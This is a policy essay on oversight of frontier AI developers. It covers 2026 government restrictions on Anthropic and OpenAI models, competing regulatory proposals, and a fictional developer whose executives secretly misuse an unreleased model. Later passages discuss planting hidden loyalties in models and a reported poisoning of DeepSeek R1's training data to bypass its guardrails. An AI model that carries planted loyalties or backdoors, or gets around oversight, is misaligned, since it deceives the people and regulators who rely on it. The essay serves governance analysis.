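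*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said Fable would be available worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic agreed to these affirmative mandates under pressure. The withdrawal letter lets Commerce reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, but Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

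On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The executive order of 2 June had described its review of new models as voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products in an evening. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

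These cases weaken the argument that a government needs an ownership veto to stop a dangerous product, but they are much less relevant to misuse by a company's own leaders. The June order was based on exports, so it required a foreign user, just as an ownership veto requires a buyer. An American executive who asked Mythos 5 for campaign advice on 13 June would not have exported anything. The order also took the models away from customers, which may have left Anthropic's American staff as almost the only people who could use them.

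The GPT-5.6 request raises another problem because it let an administration choose which companies got a new model first. Nothing suggests the administration chose for political reasons, but no published criteria would have prevented that.

### Which proposals reach inside the company

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposed a federal law built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model anyway, just as the British government is treated as having given permission when it misses its deadline to object at Rolls-Royce.

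A separate part of the blueprint covers internal use. CAISI-certified outside assessors would periodically examine the strongest developers, giving priority to progress towards self-improving AI, "highly capable internal deployments" and the companies' internal monitoring. Their findings would go to CAISI. This disclosure duty is useful, though the blueprint does not specify how often the examinations would take place. The blueprint's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower and covers deployed models.

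In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating AI models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each large model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. His November principles, quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, go further. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and the government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases. Evaluators inside every frontier company would have roughly the same access as employees.

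| Proposal | Public release | Internal use | Can the government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Not covered | No |
| OpenAI, June | Compulsory evaluation | Periodic outside assessments | No |
| Amodei, June | Compulsory testing | Not the main target | Yes, releases |
| Amodei, November | Compulsory testing | Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a waiting period | Yes, including internal training and deployment |

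The power to block an internal deployment is the conduct veto from the sample clause, except that it comes from a statute instead of a share. Leaders could still evade it by hiding a model, but the risk assessments and the evaluators would give the government a better chance of learning about the model in time to act.

The larger gap is in what the tests cover. The November plan names biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other key national security risks. An executive who uses a well-behaved model to make a fortune and buy political influence may present none of these. Amodei knows about the danger, because the June essay warns that AI could enable "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". But that warning comes in a chapter on the state and civil liberties, which proposes accountability rules for autonomous weapons. Concentrated power is not among the four risks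 in the testing plan.

A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Like California's definition of catastrophic risk, those thresholds could leave out a stolen election.

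Bills already before Congress do little more to regulate internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. Participation would be mandatory, but the penalty is tied to deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three measures that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These aim to restrain China's AI development and don't govern how an American company's leaders use its models.

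### The critics' case

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December. The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually so that newcomers can't afford to comply. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already attracted the same charge.

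In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share was likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

The charge fits some duties better than others. Compulsory testing costs a start-up a larger share of its budget than it costs Anthropic. A waiting period that applies to everyone tends to preserve the current ranking of companies, which benefits the leader. But a duty to disclose the strongest internal models and share access to them burdens the leading company most, because a follower has little to disclose. If the aim is to prevent hoarding, lawmakers could apply the duties only to companies whose internal models are well ahead of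 anything on sale, which would avoid covering newcomers by accident.

Others think the plan does too little. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management alone can make the risks acceptable. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. OpenAI's blueprint would instead override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework exists. A single set of rules is easier to follow but would leave fewer independent bodies able to punish a leader who had helped the president into office.

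The events of June support those who distrust the government. An administration that can withdraw a product on 90 minutes' notice could use a power over internal training to reward friends and punish critics. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would help with orders to stop, but it would help less if officials failed to act against a company that was useful to them, because a court can more easily review a decision than a failure to make one. A duty with a fixed deadline and several recipients is safer in that case, since a breach doesn't depend on any one official noticing or caring.

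None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, and that a bipartisan override was possible but unlikely.

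A government negotiating for a stake doesn't have to wait for Congress to place duties on the developer, because the agreement that creates its veto can also contain those duties. Just as US Steel promised to invest, an AI developer could promise to report its internal models within 14 days and to admit evaluators it can't dismiss. But the government would find it harder to get the developer to sign without a foreign takeover to approve in return.

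## Choosing a combination and testing it on one case

A government that negotiates such an agreement probably won't get every safeguard it asks for, so it needs to know what each one would add. An invented case helps here. Marlow is a fictional AI developer in California, and its year goes as follows:

- On 1 January, Marlow starts using a new model internally. The model is nine months ahead of the best public one. The leadership postpones the release for safety testing, and about 60 researchers get access.
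- In February, the chief executive gives five people a version that doesn't refuse requests, and tells the security team to keep their sessions out of the logs.
- In March, the five start a private fund that trades on the model's analysis.
- In May, they begin using the model to plan the campaign of a friendly candidate for governor.
- In August, they give part of the fund's profits to the campaign.
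- On 1 October, other companies have caught up, and Marlow releases the model.
- In November, the candidate wins.

Nobody sells a share in Marlow, and none of its assets leaves the company. Suppose also that the trades and donations are legal, so financial and election regulators have no reason to step in.

### A transaction veto alone

Suppose the federal government holds a golden share that requires its consent for a sale of Marlow, a change of control or a transfer of important assets. The model, including the version the five people use, stays on Marlow's own servers. The fund trades shares in other companies. In October, customers get access to the model but not to its weights. None of this requires consent, so the government receives no request all year.

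SB 53 applies regardless of who owns the shares, so outsiders might still learn that the model exists. By the end of March, Marlow would normally send California's Office of Emergency Services any summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, though it can set a different schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The summary would leave out the private fund. SB 53 also requires Marlow's published safety framework to address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but in this case the chief executive is getting around it.

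A worried engineer could write to the same office. The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, lets members of the public report a critical safety incident and state whether it involved internal use. But five people trading shares would hardly count as such an incident.

The federal government might see the model around 1 September, in its voluntary 30-day review. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft of the executive order proposed 90 days, which would have moved the date to early July. By then the fund would have been trading for about four months, and reviewers who tested the model would find nothing wrong with it.

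### A veto that also lists conduct

Now suppose Marlow also needs the golden shareholder's consent to deploy internally any model with at least twice the time horizon of the best public one, or to remove such a model's refusals or logging. Sixty researchers will use the model, so Marlow's leaders can't easily hide it. They give the required 20 business days' notice in early December.

The government doesn't want to hold back its country's leading developer, so it consents. In February, the chief executive needs the government's consent again, this time for the five people, but doesn't ask for it. The government can't see the register or the logs, so it depends on a tip to find out. If only three employees know of the access, the chance of a tip is about 14 percent under the earlier assumptions.

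The veto also lapses before the campaign ends. The model stays the same while public models improve, so its lead shrinks by a month every month. In mid-June the lead falls below 3.6 months, and the model no longer has twice the time horizon of the best public one. After that, the five people don't need consent, although they are still planning the campaign. A drafter can fix this by keeping any model that has met the threshold covered until its release.

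### The wider veto with monitoring

If an outside evaluator also has live copies of the register, the usage logs and the computing accounts, they can discover the private use in February. The register lists five new people with access to a version without refusals, but the logs contain no sessions for any of them. That is odd, because people who get special access to a model rarely leave it unused. An evaluator who compares the two records every week would notice the mismatch within days, before the fund makes its first trade.

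The government can then use its veto, since removing the refusals and the logging needed its consent. Early detection also makes the government more likely to use it. In February, before the campaign starts, a president has no candidate to protect, but by August the president might prefer not to know about the misuse.

The chief executive could keep the unrestricted version off the register, and the evaluator would then have to find it running on the servers. The leadership might also control what the evaluator can pass on. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions when it admitted METR's team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With a similar right, Marlow's leaders could remove the five names for security reasons. An agreement could allow redactions in what the evaluator publishes but not in what it sends to the government.

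The hoarding continues, because the veto gives the government no power to order a release.

### Monitoring with affirmative mandates

Suppose instead that there is no veto but the evaluator stays. Marlow must report a new internal model within 14 days, get two independent approvals before anyone removes a safeguard, and give several outside bodies access after 60 days. The agreement lets both a federal regulator and California's attorney general enforce these duties.

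The regulator has a report on the model by 15 January. In February, Marlow's software blocks the chief executive's instruction until two people have signed it. If either refuses, the five people don't get their version. If both sign, the evaluator can see their names and the reason they gave.

In early March, a federal agency, a state regulator and a university start using the model. It is still seven months ahead of public models, so the five would keep a large advantage over other traders. But the leadership no longer has sole access, and the regulators could use the model to look for strange patterns in the markets.

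Even with these three duties in place, two approvers who depend on the chief executive might both accept "treasury analysis" as a reason. Once they had signed, the five could trade and plan a campaign without breaching any duty, because none forbids private use. The approval rule should therefore require a specific company purpose and penalise anyone who knowingly signs a false one.

| Scheme | When outsiders first know of the model | When they could first know of the private use | Who could act | What could still go wrong |
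|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction veto alone | About the end of March, in a confidential summary to California | Perhaps never | Nobody, unless someone breaks another law | The whole plan goes ahead |
| Veto that also lists conduct | Early December, from the company's notice | Only if somebody leaks it | The veto holder | The chief executive doesn't ask for consent, and the model drops out of the definition in June |
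| Wider veto with monitoring | Early December | February | The veto holder | The holder does nothing, and the company still doesn't have to release the model |
| Monitoring with affirmative mandates | By 15 January | February | The federal regulator or the state attorney general | Both approvers give in, or the leadership gets rid of the duties |

The conduct veto gives the earliest warning that the model exists, six weeks before the reporting duty does. A drafter could make the reporting duty work as early by requiring the report before internal use begins. The date of warning about the private use moves to February only when somebody outside can read the records.

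### A veto that protects the other safeguards

Marlow's leaders might respond to the regulator's first awkward questions by trying to escape the duties. In April, for example, the chief executive could ask shareholders to delete them from the charter, or move the company to a country where the evaluator has no rights. These are corporate acts of the kind that an ownership veto handles well. A clause to stop them might read:

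1. *Consent.* The company shall not take any of these steps without the written consent of both holders:
   - moving its legal home, its headquarters or the computers that store its model weights out of the United States
   - selling, licensing or copying the weights to anyone whose records the evaluator cannot inspect, including another company in the same group
   - weakening the articles that set out the monitoring, the duties or this veto.
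2. *Results.* Any other step, or series of steps, needs consent if it would end the evaluator's access to a record or leave a duty without effect.
3. *Notice.* The company shall give both holders and the evaluator 60 days' notice. Silence counts as refusal.
4. *Remedy.* A step without consent has no legal effect. Either holder, or the evaluator, may ask a court to stop or reverse it.

The two holders could be the federal government and California's attorney general. The clause borrows from Rolls-Royce's articles of association but closes their gaps on transfers within the group and missed deadlines.

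The four questions give different results for different steps. Take a charter change first. It is on the list. Shareholders have to vote on it, so the chance that the holders hear of it in time might be 0.95. If each holder would wrongly consent 30 percent of the time, and they decide independently, both would consent 9 percent of the time, so the chance of a refusal is 0.91. A court can treat a forbidden charter change as void, so the chance of compliance might also be 0.95. The clause would stop the change with a probability of

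1 × 0.95 × 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82

With a single holder, the figure would be about 0.63. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, but there are good reasons to set them high.

Copying the weights is also on the list, but an engineer could do it overnight without telling anyone. If the chance of timely notice is only 0.3, the clause stops the copy with a probability of about 0.26, and a court can't do much about weights that are already on a foreign server. Better monitoring would help. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends protections for a developer's systems that include strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. If these raised the chance of notice to 0.7, the probability of stopping the copy would rise to about 0.61. The veto keeps the leadership from abolishing the monitoring that lets the veto's holders act in time.

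The clause has two drawbacks. Many developers sell access to their models through cloud companies, which would have to accept inspections or wait for consent. And because both holders have to agree, either one can block a sensible change. The word "weakening" limits this second problem, because the company can strengthen the monitoring without asking anyone.

The clause only ensures that the safeguards that might have stopped the chief executive in February still exist in April. The clause itself would not have stopped the chief executive.

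### Overseers who misuse their access

An evaluator who reads the five people's sessions in June would learn a candidate's whole campaign strategy. If the evaluator worked for an official of the rival party, monitoring meant to protect the election could help that party win it. Requiring a second person's approval to open sessions, as is done to protect employees' privacy, would reduce this danger.

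A more serious worry is that a government evaluator could influence the models' loyalties. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a Foundation for American Innovation article by Dillingham and colleagues, argues that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties could also let it shape the model. Officials wouldn't have to give an order, because a company may try to guess what the evaluator wants when the executive branch also controls chip export licences, antitrust cases and large contracts. Those contracts include 2025 Pentagon agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each.

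The article's main precedent is the pressure that Biden administration officials put on social media platforms to remove posts during the pandemic. Two federal courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was constitutional. A developer that gave in to similar pressure over a model couldn't count on a court to rule on it.

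One reply, suggested by Dillingham and colleagues, is to put the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. They add that developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure could truthfully tell an official that it could not plant a loyalty undetected. That answer is convincing only if the evaluators have the weights and the training data. Congress also has loyalties of its own, particularly when the president's party controls it.

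Another reply is that keeping evaluators out would not remove the danger. The president's power over chips and contracts doesn't depend on evaluators, and tampering doesn't always require inside access. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this text let users get past the model's guardrails. A hidden loyalty would be much harder to plant this way than a simple trigger, so insiders are still the greater threat. An agreement can let evaluators read the weights and training data but not change them, and can require a log of everything they open. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run programmes against insider threats, and these should cover the evaluators too.

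### A state that profits from its stake

If the government also owned part of Marlow, its financial interest could weaken its oversight. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to clear away regulations and suppress competition. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they think this has made the Norwegian state less willing to act on the climate without making the companies greener. They likewise argue that American public pension funds' duty to earn money outweighs any wish to direct companies in the public interest.

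The larger the public stake, the more the public fund would lose if a safety rule lowered the company's value. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly looking for funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that price, a 5 percent stake is worth $70 billion. If a strict new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $7 billion. With the 50 percent stake that Senator Sanders proposes, it would lose $70 billion, and officials would be under pressure to soften the rule.

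Sanders and Schneier would separate revenue from control. The government would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use, or a tax on the text that models process. To influence the industry, it would build a "public option", a publicly run model that private companies have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built by public institutions.

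A tax doesn't remove the conflict completely, because a treasury that relies on AI taxes also gains when people use more AI. But tax revenue changes gradually, whereas share prices can fall on the day a government announces a rule, so the pressure should be weaker. The public option has a bigger limitation. Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the leading models on performance. A public model like that wouldn't narrow Marlow's nine-month lead or help anyone find out what the five people were doing.

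Their argument supports golden shares more than they might expect. The US Steel share pays no dividend, so the government gains nothing from it when the company's profits rise. A government that wants both money and oversight could raise the money through taxes and hold the protective veto through a share with no economic value. If it also wants an ordinary stake, a separate fund should manage that stake and have no part in decisions about the veto.

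R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to the control as well as the money. It uses "golden share" for any partial state ownership, which it argues leads to stagnation and political interference. In its account, Deutsche Telekom used government backing to protect its old copper network while other countries built faster broadband. When production problems delayed the Airbus A380 by more than two years, French and German leaders bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. It then blocked the board's attempt to keep one vote per share, with the help of a law that gives long-term shareholders double votes.

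These cases vary in strength. German broadband may have been slow for several reasons, and R Street itself describes the results at Airbus as mixed, since the company became a rival to Boeing. The Renault case is the most relevant because the state used its votes to protect its own influence, and the holder of a protective veto might do the same. The clause for Marlow reduces that risk by protecting an evaluator's access and a published list of duties without giving the holder more votes.

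R Street's best point is that an AI company's product is information, so a government with power over the company might influence what its models tell people. This is a strong reason to avoid a long list of conduct triggers, since each request for consent gives officials a chance to ask for something in return. A veto that applies only when the company tries to weaken its safeguards gives them far fewer chances.

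Supporters of public ownership answer that elected governments ought to have this influence. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty* reproduces an exchange in which the policy expert Todd Tucker says greater democratic control is a bigger reason for public stakes than money. The blogger replies that ownership might only produce bureaucratic control, in which a few experts make technical decisions without much transparency. The blogger prefers detailed legislation, despite being sceptical of regulation in many other areas, and adds that Europeans who already worry about relying on ChatGPT would worry more if the US government owned part of OpenAI. Marlow's case favours legislation on this point, because a government with half of Marlow's votes would still have needed the register to learn about the five people, and a law can give an evaluator the register without any votes.

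### Dividing the powers

The simplest arrangement leaves the checking to the company. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control it calls for: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks these safeguards, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Its safeguards concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended. Marlow's model did what its users wanted, so a company could follow the accord and still miss the problem.

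Someone also has to pay for company-run checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, a government with a stake in Marlow shouldn't be its evaluator. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will itself pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators in the company, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A levy on all large developers could replace direct payment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June policy proposal also included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop a developer from choosing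 the most lenient one.

A single federal agency would be more independent of the company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, suggested that government-run assessments could be faster and perhaps more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. It also warned that, because of the blueprint's deadline, compulsory testing is only as strong as the agency's capacity. A single agency also gives a president one place to apply pressure.

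Splitting the work among several bodies has its own risks. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that systems under executive control, especially in security and the military, often escaped formal oversight, while fragmented systems spread responsibility so widely that nobody was accountable. They studied governments' use of AI rather than the regulation of AI developers, but Marlow's overseers could fail in the same two ways.

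The choice depends partly on how many bodies have to agree. Suppose the bodies are a federal regulator, a state attorney general and an evaluator who answers to Congress. Each has an 80 percent chance of acting on a real breach and a 10 percent chance of trying to misuse a given power, and they decide independently.

| Rule | Chance of acting on a real breach | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.1% |
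| Any two must agree | 90% | 3% |
| Any one can act alone | 99% | 27% |

The right rule therefore depends on how much damage a power could do in the wrong hands. Any one of the three holders should be able to act alone to ask who signed an approval, publish that a signature is missing or go to court. These powers are fairly harmless because a judge or the public can assess the result. Halting a training run or ordering a change to a model could help a government punish a critic or plant a loyalty in the model, so at least two holders should have to agree. The holders' real chances of failing won't be fully independent, since one political party may control both the presidency and Congress, which is a reason to include a state.

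These bodies also need a way to get information without the company's cooperation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which models AI governance on the separation of powers, proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. It also suggests periodic reauthorisation as a check, by analogy with emergency powers that lapse unless renewed. An expiry date would restrain an overseer who abused the access, but Marlow's leaders could wait for the access to expire. Requiring a vote every few years, and continuing the monitoring until the vote takes place, would avoid that problem.

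Private lawsuits would add a check that no official controls. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports this proposal. Both think liability alone can't ensure safety, and Marlow shows why. The traders who lost money to the fund don't know they were trading against an unreleased model, and a campaign's good advice gives voters no grounds to sue.

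For Marlow, the most useful division would have the evaluator send each alert to all three bodies at once. In February, all three would receive the same five names. If the federal regulator did nothing, the attorney general could still demand the two approvals, and the regulator would later have to explain its inaction to Congress.
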